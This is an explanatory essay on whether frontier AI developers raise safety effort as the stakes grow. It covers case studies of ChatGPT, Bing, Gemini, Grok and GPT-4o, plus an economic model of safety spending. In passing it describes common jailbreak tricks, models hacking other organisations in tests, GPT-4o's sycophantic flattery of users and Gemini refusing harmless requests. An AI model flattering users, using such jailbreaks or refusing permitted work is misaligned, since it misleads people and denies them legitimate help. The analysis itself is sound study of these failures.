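# Whether frontier AI developers' safety effort scales with the stakes of failure

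## What is the dispute, and what would it mean for effort to scale with the stakes?

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Much of what they spend goes into making models more capable. Some of it goes into making the models less likely to cause harm, and the staff, computing power, time and forgone revenue that a developer puts to this use make up its safety effort. (Forgone revenue counts because a company that delays a launch, or blocks a profitable use, pays for its caution in lost sales.)

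The harm that AI models could do has changed quickly. In 2022 a chatbot could insult a user or invent a fact. More than a hundred experts reported in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. In July 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed that some of their models had hacked into other organisations during tests, according to The Korea Times' *AI industry debate* (2026).

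According to the scaling claim, developers put more effort into safety when a failure could do more damage to the world. If this is true, the embarrassing failures of early chatbots are poor evidence of how the same companies will handle a dangerous system, but if not, later failures may be similar.

### The argument from chatbot failures

A developer makes a chatbot in two stages, as the careers charity 80,000 Hours explained to lay readers in *What Bing's chatbot can tell us about AI risk* in early 2023. The developer first trains a large language model on an enormous quantity of text, until the model is good at continuing whatever text it receives. This model will finish an article or a poem, but it has no particular tendency to be helpful or polite. People then mark its outputs as good or bad, and further training shifts the model towards outputs like the good ones. Engineers call this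 reinforcement learning from human feedback. The model picks up a tendency to refuse from many marked examples, without anyone writing a rule about weapons or racist jokes. The developer finds out only afterwards how far that tendency extends to requests unlike the examples.

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model do what its developer trained it to refuse. *MechaHitler*, a 2025 video by 80,000 Hours about a scandal at xAI, lists some common ones: putting the request in a strange format, asking the model to play a character, and telling it about a grandmother whose bedtime stories were about lethal weapons.

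Within weeks of ChatGPT's release at the end of November 2022, critics were arguing that if a company's best effort could not make a chatbot behave acceptably, the public had little reason to expect that the company could control a far more capable system in charge of something vital. Their reasoning was roughly that OpenAI badly wanted a chatbot that no journalist could provoke into bigoted statements, and had put very able people on the problem with the best technique available, yet users jailbroke the result in thousands of ways. The people who worked on such systems also freely admitted that they had no better method for the much stronger AI that would exist in ten years.

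The argument depends mostly on two of those steps. Without the claim that OpenAI tried hard, the jailbreaks might show only that the company did not much care, and without the admission that no better method was available, they show only that one early method was weak.

In 2023 Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI admitted, about the most extreme case of an AI much smarter than people, that "we don't have a solution for steering or controlling a potentially superintelligent AI". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards such an AI as a threat to human survival, quotes the sentence in *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs* (2026). There was less evidence that OpenAI had tried hard. The company had not released details of its training, so critics inferred the effort from its obvious motive and from a smaller project at Redwood Research, a safety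 nonprofit. Redwood had said that it needed to find and penalise about six thousand bad outputs just to halve the rate at which a story-writing model produced them.

The critics expected chatbots to become more secure than they have. They thought repeated patching might bring OpenAI to the ordinary standard of computer security, where a few determined experts can break in and everyone else uses the product as intended. They worried about a system in which even one failure would be a disaster, or one smart enough to behave well only while its developer watched. MIRI makes much the same case today with newer examples. When a model misbehaves, its engineers cannot look up the faulty line of code, so they patch by trial and error, and people often find jailbreaks within hours of a release.

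### The rebuttal and its four premises

In February 2023 Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, which ran on an OpenAI model, threatened users and told a reporter that it loved him. Responding to the alarm, an 80,000 Hours author offered a "best guess" that companies have more reason to be careful as their systems become more dangerous. Bing could be cruel, but it would tell users little that they couldn't easily find online, so the author saw its release as more like shipping buggy software than releasing a machine that could kill people. On this view, Bing is weak evidence about what a company would do with a much more dangerous model.

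In the same piece, the author conceded that Bing was a sign that the AI race was heating up and that companies trying to win it might release systems before they were ready. The author thought this likely "whether they're dangerous or not", and found it especially worrying if someone might build a dangerous system without realising it, which the author considered unlikely for large catastrophes, though possible. Incentives depend on what a developer believes, so a company that misjudges how dangerous its model is will match its care to the danger it thinks the model poses.

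The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith had already made this argument more carefully in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He points out that people would mostly not fly if engineers could not build reliable aeroplanes, and that such restraint becomes more likely as the stakes of failure rise. In the worst cases, he adds, the decision-makers' own lives are at risk. But he does not conclude that developers will hold dangerous systems back. A system that is plainly out of control is useless and will stay in the laboratory. He worries about a system that passes its tests and is enormously useful, because competition, profit and real social needs will all give developers reasons to release it.

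Developers have said that their own safety effort scales with the stakes. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI wrote that it was "becoming increasingly cautious" as its systems came closer to artificial general intelligence (AGI), its term for AI systems generally smarter than humans. It also wanted the ratio of safety progress to capability progress to increase, a more demanding aim than spending more on safety each year.

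In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, Scott Alexander (2023), a blogger on the pessimistic side, replied by comparing OpenAI's plan to ExxonMobil promising to do everything environmentalists ask as soon as climate change starts to be a real threat. He questions who would decide when that moment had come, and whether an oil company would ever conclude that it had. Alexander grants that the promise is more believable from an AI company, because warming does harm gradually, whereas early chatbots hurt hardly anyone. He also gives a reason to delay caution. A careful developer two years ahead of its rivals might do more good by using that lead just before dangerous systems arrive than by using it on chatbots. But he objects that leads disappear quickly (rivals matched OpenAI's language and image models within months) and that the plan depends entirely on companies that "turn into model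 citizens when the stakes get higher".

Written out as an argument that ought to reassure someone, the rebuttal has four premises:

1. The famous chatbot failures came from low effort.
2. Effort was low because little was at stake.
3. Developers will raise their effort as the stakes rise.
4. The extra effort will bring enough control.

The 80,000 Hours article made only part of this argument. Its author attributed Bing's failures to gaps in its training and partly to the low danger involved, and guessed that incentives for care would grow, but did not address whether that care would be enough. Someone who accepts only the claims about past failures can conclude that those failures are poor evidence of how developers will behave with stronger models, which leaves that question open.

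To judge whether the failures came from low effort, one would want to know what training each chatbot had, how long its developer tested it, and whether the faults went away once the developer did more. The two camps also started from different products, so both could be right about their own example. The pessimists had ChatGPT in mind, on which OpenAI seems to have worked hard, while 80,000 Hours was writing about Bing. Holden Karnofsky, who writes about catastrophic risks from AI, suspected in *What does Bing Chat tell us about AI risk?* (2023) that Bing had had less of the training that makes a chatbot polite, which could be "straightforward to fix".

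Motive is harder to establish. 80,000 Hours itself suggested that Bing's troubles might have come from pressure inside Microsoft to ship before Google did, poor communication between Microsoft and OpenAI, or complications from Microsoft's technical requirements. None of these is a judgement that little was at stake, and the pressure to beat Google might well increase with a more valuable product. Internal documents would be the best evidence of motive. Without them, one can look for careless launches where the developer knew that a lot could go wrong.

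The scaling claim is the prediction that effort will rise with the stakes, and the evidence for or against it is mostly a record of what developers have done over time. That record includes the number of safety staff, the share of computing power given to safety, delayed launches, and the length of pre-release testing, in which developers check a model for dangerous abilities and unwanted behaviour before the public can use it. Comparing safeguards within one model also helps, since a developer that responds to stakes should restrict answers about pathogens more heavily than rude jokes. Economic models of how much care a firm will take show what to expect from a company that cares only about profit.

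Much of this record comes from two kinds of document, system cards and safety frameworks. In a system card, a developer reports a model's tests and safeguards, usually at release. A safety framework is a developer's written policy on which protections apply when a model reaches a given level of dangerous ability. A level that triggers stronger protection is called a capability threshold. One of Anthropic's thresholds, for example, is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Twelve companies had published safety frameworks by December 2025, nine of them with capability thresholds, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities. In a safety framework, a developer in effect promises to scale its safety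 effort with the stakes, and outsiders can check whether it keeps that promise.

Safety effort is anticipatory when a developer increases it in response to a forecast or test result, before any harm occurs, and reactive when the increase follows an incident. A long record of reactive effort would support the scaling claim for harms that people can survive and learn from, but it would give little reassurance about a harm that can happen only once.

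Staffing figures cannot show that the extra effort will bring enough control. That is a technical claim that depends on how failure rates respond to more work and how well tests predict a model's behaviour after release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judges that jailbreaks have become more difficult, but that users can still sometimes get harmful outputs by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps. It also finds that performance on tests before release does not reliably predict real-world risk. Karnofsky expected Bing's behaviour to improve but took little comfort from this, because an easy change "might even provide false reassurance".

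Opinion remains divided. The narrator of a 2025 video from 80,000 Hours, the organisation that had earlier dismissed the Bing episode, took xAI's scandal as a sign of "insufficient control, insufficient caution" and said that companies lack incentives to do better. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, is less worried, and holds that safety is "amenable to well-understood market and regulatory interventions", in remarks printed in 2025 by O'Reilly, a technology publisher. By September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were calling for a slowdown. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, replied that companies which want to slow down can simply do so, according to Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible* (2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that a joint slowdown would need a waiver from competition law. Their underlying disagreement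 is about whether a developer that sees the danger can be expected to raise its effort alone.

### Whose stakes, and how to measure the response

"Stakes" can mean two things in this dispute. Public stakes are the damage a failure would do to the world. Private stakes are the part of that damage that falls on the developer, including lost reputation and sales. A chatbot scandal can have low public stakes and high private ones. If a chatbot praises Hitler and screenshots spread, some people are offended or hurt, but nobody builds a weapon and no power station fails. The developer, meanwhile, may have to withdraw its product in the week of a launch and explain itself to advertisers and legislators. If its customers leave for a rival, the developer loses all the revenue they brought in, but the world loses very little because the rival serves them instead.

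The premise that little was at stake with ChatGPT and Bing holds only for the public stakes. OpenAI and Microsoft had strong private reasons to avoid the headlines they got. If developers respond mainly to private stakes, the early chatbots were already a reasonable test of what they do when they want to prevent a failure.

For the most dangerous failures, the harm to the world can exceed the developer's own losses. Those losses could still be large. Carlsmith cites estimates that the 737 MAX crashes cost Boeing about $20 billion directly and tens of billions more in cancelled orders. But a company cannot lose more than it has, and an engineered pandemic could cost the world far more than any company is worth. Carlsmith compares this to climate change, where emitters do not bear most of the harm they cause.

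Economists have a standard way to express how strongly one quantity responds to another, which they call an elasticity. Applied to safety effort, it is:

scaling = percentage change in safety effort ÷ percentage change in stakes

A value of 1 means that effort grows in proportion to the stakes. A value of 0 means that effort does not respond to the stakes, and a value in between means that effort grows proportionally less than the stakes.

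Suppose a developer doubles its safety staff from 50 to 100 people while the damage its worst plausible failure could do grows tenfold, from $1 billion to $10 billion. Staff are up by 100% and possible damage by 900%, so scaling is 100 ÷ 900, or about 0.11. With increases this large, the result depends somewhat on the period measured. If the developer repeated the same changes, staff would be 4 times and possible damage 100 times their starting levels. The formula would then give 300 ÷ 9,900, or about 0.03, although the company's behaviour had not changed. Dividing the logarithms of the growth multiples instead gives log 2 ÷ log 10, or about 0.30, after either one round or two. Both methods put the developer far below 1.

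A developer can also double its safety staff while its relative safety effort falls. Relative effort is safety effort as a share of what a developer spends on everything, or on making models more capable. If the invented company grew from 1,000 employees to 4,000 in the same period, its safety share fell from 5% to 2.5%. The company could then truthfully say that its safety team had doubled, even if a critic was also right that safety's share of the staff had halved.

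For real companies, the estimate of stakes is the weak point because nobody can reliably quantify the worst thing a model might do. Observers instead use proxies, such as test scores or the capability thresholds a model has crossed. These are usually good enough to show whether effort rose or fell, and sometimes whether it lagged badly, but they are too rough to support a precise figure for how effort scales with stakes.

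Even a good figure would leave out what the effort achieves. Expected harm is the probability of a failure multiplied by the damage it would do. When the damage grows tenfold, expected harm stays level only if the probability falls to a tenth of what it was. Suppose the invented developer began with a 1% chance per year of its $1 billion failure, which is an expected harm of $10 million a year. The damage then rises to $10 billion and the safety staff doubles. What happens to expected harm depends on how much those extra 50 people accomplish:

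| Effect of doubling the staff on the chance of failure | New chance per year | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | 1% | $100 million |
| Cuts it to a half | 0.5% | $50 million |
| Cuts it to a quarter | 0.25% | $25 million |
| Cuts it to a tenth | 0.1% | $10 million |

The table follows a general rule, assuming both responses are steady. Let *e* be the scaling figure in its logarithmic form, and let *b* be the corresponding figure for how strongly the probability falls as effort rises, so that *b* is 1 when doubling the effort halves the probability. Expected harm then stays level when *e* × *b* = 1 and grows when the product is smaller. A developer with *e* at 0.30 needs *b* at about 3.3, which is the last row of the table. If safety work is less productive, with *b* at only 0.5, then *e* has to be 2, and a tenfold rise in possible damage requires a hundredfold rise in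 effort.

There are three separate questions: whether effort rises at all, whether it rises in proportion to the stakes, and whether it is enough. The invented developer's effort rises, but not in proportion to the stakes. The staff list doesn't show whether it is enough, because that also depends on how productive safety work is. A doubling of effort might be enough if the work were very productive, while even a tenfold increase might fall short if it were not.

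Keeping expected harm constant as the stakes rise is also a lenient standard for "enough" effort. Carlsmith notes that small risks run by many developers can add up to a large one, and that some failures leave nobody able to learn from them. His example is a laboratory storing an engineered virus that could kill almost everyone, which he writes should be able to withstand a nuclear attack even though a bridge need not.

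## Did the famous chatbot failures come from a lack of effort?

The rebuttal starts with the claims that the famous failures came from low effort and that effort was low because little was at stake. Six episodes between late 2022 and early 2026 are a fair test of these claims, because company post-mortems, leaked documents and former employees' accounts show at least roughly what each developer did beforehand and what it knew.

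A chatbot can fail in public because its developer skipped a known precaution, took a precaution that didn't work, or launched despite a warning. Skipped precautions support the rebuttal's claim about effort, since the company could do better next time just by taking them. Precautions that failed count against it, because more effort helps only if it leads to a better method. Overruled warnings are harder to interpret. The company had the knowledge it needed and decided badly, but managers who ignore a warning about flattery might or might not ignore one about a weapon.

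### ChatGPT and Gemini: precautions that failed

OpenAI did a good deal of work on ChatGPT's behaviour before releasing it in November 2022. It first trained the model on sample conversations in which people had written both the user's and the assistant's parts, as 80,000 Hours noted. People then graded the model's answers, marking down racist language and instructions for building weapons.

Users soon got such answers out of ChatGPT anyway, which counts against the rebuttal. OpenAI had penalized answers involving bigotry or weapons, but the penalties did not carry over to disguised requests.

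OpenAI could no doubt have paid for more marking or tested in private for longer, and the critics were partly guessing when they said it had tried hard. Later events are better evidence. OpenAI and its rivals have had four years, far more money and strong commercial reasons to stop jailbreaks, yet they have only made jailbreaks harder to find. A lack of effort therefore cannot have been the only problem in 2022.

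The jailbreaks did OpenAI little visible commercial harm. By spring 2025, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI had reason to fear bad headlines beforehand, but in hindsight the company itself seems to have had less to lose than the critics assumed. That supports the rebuttal a little, since OpenAI might have worked harder on a fault that drove customers away.

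The image generator in Google's Gemini chatbot failed in February 2024 partly because of Google's precautions. Users found that it put people of various ethnicities into historical scenes where they did not belong, often leaving out white people. Raghavan (2024), a Google executive, explained in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that the company had tuned the feature to avoid violent images, sexual images and pictures of real people, and to show a range of people when a user asked for, say, football players. But the tuning did not account for requests where a range made no sense. Over time the model also became far more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests.

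Google's effort to avoid one embarrassment produced another. Catching the mistake required no new science, and a few dozen test requests for historical figures would probably have been enough. Raghavan promised extensive testing before the feature came back, which suggests that Google had tested too little the first time. I therefore wouldn't count Gemini as purely a failure of method, because it also resulted from a skipped check.

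Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'* reported that Google switched off Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people about three weeks after launching it, on the Thursday of the week the images went viral. The most obvious harm to Google was losing the feature.

### Bing and Grok's posts: precautions skipped

OpenAI warned Microsoft in early 2023 not to rush GPT-4 into Bing without further training, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing*. Microsoft launched its Bing chatbot, built on GPT-4, that February anyway. The Journal relied on unnamed sources, but what users saw fits their account. 80,000 Hours thought the most likely explanations for the chatbot's behaviour were too little human feedback, poor-quality feedback, or a weaker version of the training method,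 and it mentioned speculation that Microsoft had used no human feedback. Any of these would be an ordinary shortfall in training. ChatGPT had been public for two months when Bing's chatbot launched, and although people could trick it into offensive answers, it wasn't known for threatening them.

Microsoft had worked on safety before the launch. Sarah Bird, who led its responsible-AI engineering, said at the launch that she had worked with OpenAI on a red team, a group that attacks a model to find its faults. Mikhail Parakhin, a Microsoft executive on the Bing project, wrote on Twitter that the trouble came as "a genuine surprise". The chatbot had run for a year in several markets, mostly India and Indonesia, without similar complaints, and his team had concentrated on accuracy, security and other responsible-AI issues. But he also said the first version used a different model, so at least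 part of that year was poor evidence of how GPT-4 would behave.

Microsoft quickly limited conversation length and daily messages per user, and later loosened the limits, according to Neowin. It never had to withdraw the product. Bing is the rebuttal's best early example because the company that knew the model best had recommended a known remedy, and Microsoft launched without it.

The antisemitic posts by xAI's chatbot Grok in July 2025 followed two earlier warning signs involving its system prompt, the standing instructions a developer places ahead of each conversation. Fortune (2025) reported that in February, Grok briefly refused to use sources that said Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation, after an employee changed the prompt without asking anyone. In May, Grok engaged in Holocaust denial. xAI blamed an unauthorised change and promised checks to stop anyone from altering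 the prompt without review.

Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that xAI itself told Grok over the 4 July weekend to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". On 8 July Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". In the US Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), American lawmakers then asked the company what had become of the promised checks and whether tests before either update had shown any sign of trouble.

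xAI found the cause by experiment. Its engineers ran ablations, which means removing parts of the instructions to see which ones produce the bad behaviour, and traced it to three lines. One told Grok not to fear offending people who are politically correct, another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and a third told it to reply like a human and be engaging. The programmer Willison (2025) reproduced xAI's statement, in which the company explained that these lines led Grok to echo hate speech already present in a thread.

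xAI could have run the same experiments before the update. They require only the new prompt and some hostile posts to try it on. The New York Times later did something similar from outside the company, putting 41 political questions to Grok under its successive prompts, as The Decoder reported.

xAI gave a somewhat different emphasis in its apology. It blamed "deprecated code", according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, and stressed that the fault was independent of the underlying language model, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Musk, on the other hand, has complained that adjusting the prompt did not work because the problems lay deeper, in the model itself, as MIRI points out. If he is right, reviewing the prompt would have prevented this outburst without making Grok reliable. The timing and the ablations both suggest that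 the prompt set off the posts, but a model that praises Hitler when its developer tells it to be engaging probably has other weaknesses too.

It is hard to tell how much the posts hurt xAI. Federal agencies' records for 2025 list more than 400 uses of AI from a named supplier, of which three involved Grok or xAI and 234 involved OpenAI, according to Reuters figures in Gizmodo's *‘MechaHitler’ Is SpaceX’s Problem Now*. xAI's small share may be partly a penalty for bad behaviour, but the company was also a late entrant, and in the same year it won a Defense Department contract worth up to $200 million.

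### GPT-4o and Grok's images: warnings overruled

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and urged them towards impulsive decisions. Engineers call this tendency to please the user sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how it happened and is unusually frank about a decision that went wrong.

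During training, OpenAI scores a model's answers on several qualities and combines the scores into a reward. The update added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so this score favoured agreeable ones. The new score and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial separately, together weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy.

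OpenAI's automated tests before launch generally looked good. So did its A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version and the company compared their reactions. The A/B test was badly suited to catching sycophancy because it relied on users' approval to judge a model that OpenAI had just trained partly on users' approval. Some of the experienced staff whom OpenAI asks to chat with each new model felt that this one was slightly off, but they did not identify the problem as sycophancy. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for a while and researchers were studying emotional reliance.

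OpenAI then chose to launch on the strength of the good numbers, despite its testers' unease. Willison considered this the biggest mistake of the episode. But "slightly off" is a vague warning, and a company that stopped for every such remark would release very little. A specific test for sycophancy would have given the testers' unease more weight, and OpenAI had the expertise to build one.

By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that the update was not working as intended. It changed the system prompt that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. Losing the update and having to explain itself in public were minor setbacks for a product of that size.

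The managers behind Grok's sexualised images had much clearer warnings. In late December 2025, many users of X, Musk's social network, discovered that they could tag Grok under a photograph and have it publish an altered version with the person in a bikini or less. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, of which 23,000 appeared to show children (Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, Washington Post).

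In December xAI built its image-editing tools into X, even though safety staff at X had repeatedly told management that the tools could make illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. One person who worked on the image generator estimated that Grok had been complying with about 90% of requests to undress someone since the spring. X's filters caught child abuse images mainly by matching them against a database of known images, so they could miss newly generated ones.

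The company had also been removing precautions. It used to tell staff on several teams to skip sexual material when labelling data, so that Grok would not learn to produce it, but it had changed that rule by summer 2025. Its AI safety team had two or three people for most of the year, while rivals had dozens on similar teams. Musk was promoting a new measure of success, the number of seconds people spent with the chatbot. At a meeting shortly before the scandal, he was "really unhappy" about restrictions on the image generator, according to a source Gold quotes in *Elon Musk’s xAI under fire for failing to rein in ‘digital undressing’*.

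Better protection was available. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Gold that a developer can scan an image for children and make the model more cautious when it finds one. He said this slows responses, uses more computing power and causes the model to refuse some harmless requests. So xAI skipped known precautions as well as overruling its staff. The episode is strong evidence that low effort can cause a serious failure.

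Early in the scandal, Grok's downloads increased, with the daily average 72% higher in the first 19 days of January than in the same days of December. SpaceX, which bought xAI in February 2026, later warned investors that it could lose access to some markets because of the official inquiries, as had happened before, according to The Star's *Exclusive-SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026). By August it had set aside several hundred million dollars for litigation over X and Grok, according to Economía Digital's *Musk provisiona 354 millones en SpaceX por litigios con X y Grok* (2026). That is roughly 2% of SpaceX's 2025 revenue of $18.6 billion.

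### Did anyone decide to spend little because little was at stake?

The cases do not fall neatly into one kind each, but it is fairly clear what would have prevented most of them:

| Failure | Kind | What would probably have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's jailbreaks | Precaution failed | A training method that nobody had |
| Gemini's images | Precaution failed, check skipped | Test requests for historical scenes |
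| Bing's threats | Precaution skipped, warning overruled | The further training OpenAI recommended |
| Grok's posts | Precaution skipped | Testing the new prompt on hostile posts |
| GPT-4o's flattery | Warning overruled, test missing | A launch test for sycophancy, or a delay |
| Grok's images | Precaution skipped, warning overruled | Image checks and stricter refusals |

More effort of a familiar kind would probably have helped in five of the six cases, which largely supports the rebuttal's first premise. ChatGPT is the exception, and the pessimists built their argument on that case.

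The second premise holds only if someone at the company judged the possible harm to be small and kept the effort low for that reason. No public document shows an executive at Microsoft doing this before Bing's launch. The reported warning fits the simpler explanation that Microsoft was racing Google, since following OpenAI's advice would have slowed Microsoft down.

OpenAI comes closest to what the rebuttal describes, because it seems to have given more attention to what it considered more dangerous. Before the update that made GPT-4o flatter users, it already checked potentially frontier models for the ability to help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, and OpenAI admitted that it reviewed general behaviour less formally than the dangers it was tracking.

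But OpenAI had misjudged the stakes, so if it matched its effort to them, it relied on an out-of-date estimate. It wrote afterwards that people had begun using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had not been a primary focus, and that sycophancy could raise concerns about mental health. MIRI cites press reports of ChatGPT telling users to stop taking their medication and encouraging suicide. Those reports concern ChatGPT more broadly, so they can't all be blamed on an update that lasted a few days.

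X did class the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item" in one of the risk reports that the European Union's Digital Services Act requires of large platforms, according to Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*. None of X's three annual reports assessed Grok. The company's own safety staff were meanwhile warning of this harm, so the classification seems unlikely to have been a careful judgement on which xAI based its spending. Vergnolle concludes that the company removed Grok's guardrails, or never built them, for the sake of speed, edginess and market value.

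"Deliberately low investment" is thus a fair description of Grok's image generator, but the reason was growth and Musk's dislike of restrictions. Sexual images of children are also a grave harm. A defender of the rebuttal can reply that this harm is still far smaller than that of a mass-casualty weapon, and that xAI is an outlier. There is some support for the second point. When WIRED tried problematic prompts on several chatbots months later, ChatGPT, Meta AI and Claude blocked them all, while Gemini gave mixed results, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. Most developers were more careful than xAI with the same kind of request, but a single careless developer may be enough to cause a disaster.

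### Did the repairs hold?

The speed of the repairs suggests that the failures came from a lack of effort. If Microsoft could curb Bing's volatile behaviour within days and OpenAI could withdraw a flattering model about as quickly, neither company needed a scientific breakthrough, and both could have acted before launch.

The repairs stopped the immediate problems but did not show that the developers could fix the original products. Google turned off a feature, Microsoft shortened conversations, and OpenAI went back to an older model. OpenAI's rollback could only restore the earlier version, and staff had already been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o before the update.

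xAI's repairs were less durable. Within about a week of the antisemitic posts, users who asked the new Grok 4 for its surname could get the answer "MechaHitler". The model had no surname, so it searched the internet and found the jokes about the earlier scandal. xAI adjusted the prompt again, as Willison recorded. It had released Grok 4 without a safety report, according to Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, so outsiders could not tell what testing the model had received.

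xAI first responded to the sexualised images by restricting image generation to paying users. In mid-January 2026 it announced that it had stopped Grok's account on X from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). Siddiqui and colleagues found that Americans could still make such images in the separate Grok app. IBTimes UK reported that sexualised deepfakes of famous women were still appearing months later.

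Regulators achieved more where they had power. After pressure from Ofcom, Britain's media regulator, xAI blocked people with British internet addresses from making or viewing pornographic images in the Grok app and stopped its companion chatbots from having sexually explicit conversations with British users, according to the regulator's *Monitoring X’s response to hate and terror content, and Grok investigation latest*. xAI evidently had the technical means to restrict Grok further and used them country by country as its own legal risk grew, so its effort responded to stakes, but mostly to the stakes for the company itself.

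OpenAI made broader changes after its failure. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let problems such as deception or a bad personality block a release, even when the only evidence was a tester's impression. It also said it would keep learning about subtle problems partly from real-world use. That is a reasonable way to discover that a chatbot flatters people, because the company can withdraw the model a few days later.

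## Would a profit-seeking developer spend more on safety as the possible damage grows?

A company that cares only about money will still spend something on safety, because a failure can drive away customers, lead to lawsuits and damage its property. xAI's country-by-country restrictions on Grok are consistent with this. Economic theory shows roughly how much such a company will spend, and it supports part of the claim that safety effort scales with the stakes. Spending rises with the possible loss, but slowly, and it stops rising once the loss exceeds what the company itself can lose.

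### How much safety is worth buying

The standard model comes from the economics of accident law. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, considers someone who can make an accident less likely by taking care. The best level of care minimises the cost of the care plus the expected losses from accidents. Shavell assumes only that more care lowers the chance of an accident and that each further unit lowers it by less. To get numbers, one has to choose a particular curve, and a convenient one has every extra dollar remove the same fraction of whatever risk is left:

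total cost = *E* + *p*(*E*) × *L*, where *p*(*E*) = *p*₀ × exp(−*kE*)

Here *E* is what the company spends on safety, *L* is its loss if the failure happens, *p*₀ is the chance of failure with no spending, and *k* measures how productive the spending is.

One more dollar of spending lowers the chance of failure by *k* × *p*(*E*), so it lowers the expected loss by *k* × *p*(*E*) × *L*. The company should keep spending as long as this saving is more than a dollar, and stop when it is exactly a dollar. At that point *p*(*E*) × *L* = 1/*k*. The expected loss that remains is therefore 1/*k*, however large *L* is. Putting the formula for *p*(*E*) back in and solving for spending gives:

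*E* = (1/*k*) × ln(*p*₀ × *k* × *L*)

The natural logarithm, ln, grows very slowly, so multiplying *L* by ten always adds the same fixed sum to the best level of spending.

Suppose a developer faces a 10% chance of failure if it spends nothing, and each $100 million it spends halves that chance. Then 1/*k* is about $144 million, and the model gives these results:

| Loss if the failure happens | Best spending on safety | Remaining chance of failure | Expected loss |
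|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | nothing | 10% | $100 million |
| $10 billion | $279 million | 1.4% | $144 million |
| $100 billion | $612 million | 0.14% | $144 million |
| $1 trillion | $944 million | 0.014% | $144 million |

When the possible loss is below about $1.4 billion, even the first dollar spent on safety saves less than a dollar, so the company spends nothing on it. This is the simplest version of the rebuttal's explanation of the early chatbots. Above that level, each tenfold increase in the loss adds about $332 million to the safety budget.

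As the stakes grow a hundredfold, from $10 billion to $1 trillion, spending grows a little more than threefold, so the scaling figure in its logarithmic form is about 0.26. Despite this low figure, expected harm stays level because safety spending in this example is so productive. Relative effort can also fall without neglect. If the developer's other spending grew a hundredfold too, safety's share of the budget would shrink to about a thirtieth of what it was, and the company would still be spending the right amount on safety.

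However, the curve is generous, because it assumes that the tenth $100 million halves the risk just as the first did. Suppose instead that the developer has to double its whole safety budget each time it wants to halve the risk. If the stakes rise a hundredfold, its best response is then to spend ten times as much, and expected harm also grows tenfold. Expected harm grows to some degree whenever a 1% increase in safety effort cuts the probability of failure by a constant *b*%, approximately. The company's cheapest choice is a scaling figure of 1/(1 + *b*), so each 1% rise in the stakes lowers the probability by about *b*/(1 + *b*)%, which is always less than 1%. Even a company that pays for every dollar of damage may therefore rationally let expected harm rise with the stakes, because holding it level would cost more than it saved.

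### A company can lose only what it has

If the damage is large enough, no company pays for all of it. Lawyers call someone who cannot pay what a court orders "judgment-proof". In one of Shavell's examples, a person with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm treats the accident the same as one that would cause $30,000 of harm, because the penalty is the same. In another, an electric utility with assets of $100 million may build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, and may spend too little on making it safe.

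Suppose the developer in the table could cause $1 trillion of damage but can lose at most $100 billion. It spends only $612 million on safety because that is the best response to the $100 billion it could lose. This leaves a 0.14% chance of failure and an expected loss to society of about $1.44 billion. If the company bore the whole loss, it would spend another $332 million, and the expected loss would fall to $144 million. The extra spending would prevent about $1.3 billion of expected harm, but nearly all of that benefit would go to other people.

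Once the possible damage exceeds what the company can lose, further increases don't change how much it spends on safety. If the possible damage rose to $10 trillion, the developer would still spend $612 million, and society's expected loss would be $14.4 billion. Its spending would rise with the stakes only up to $100 billion, so a good record at lower stakes would be a misleading guide to its behavior beyond that point.

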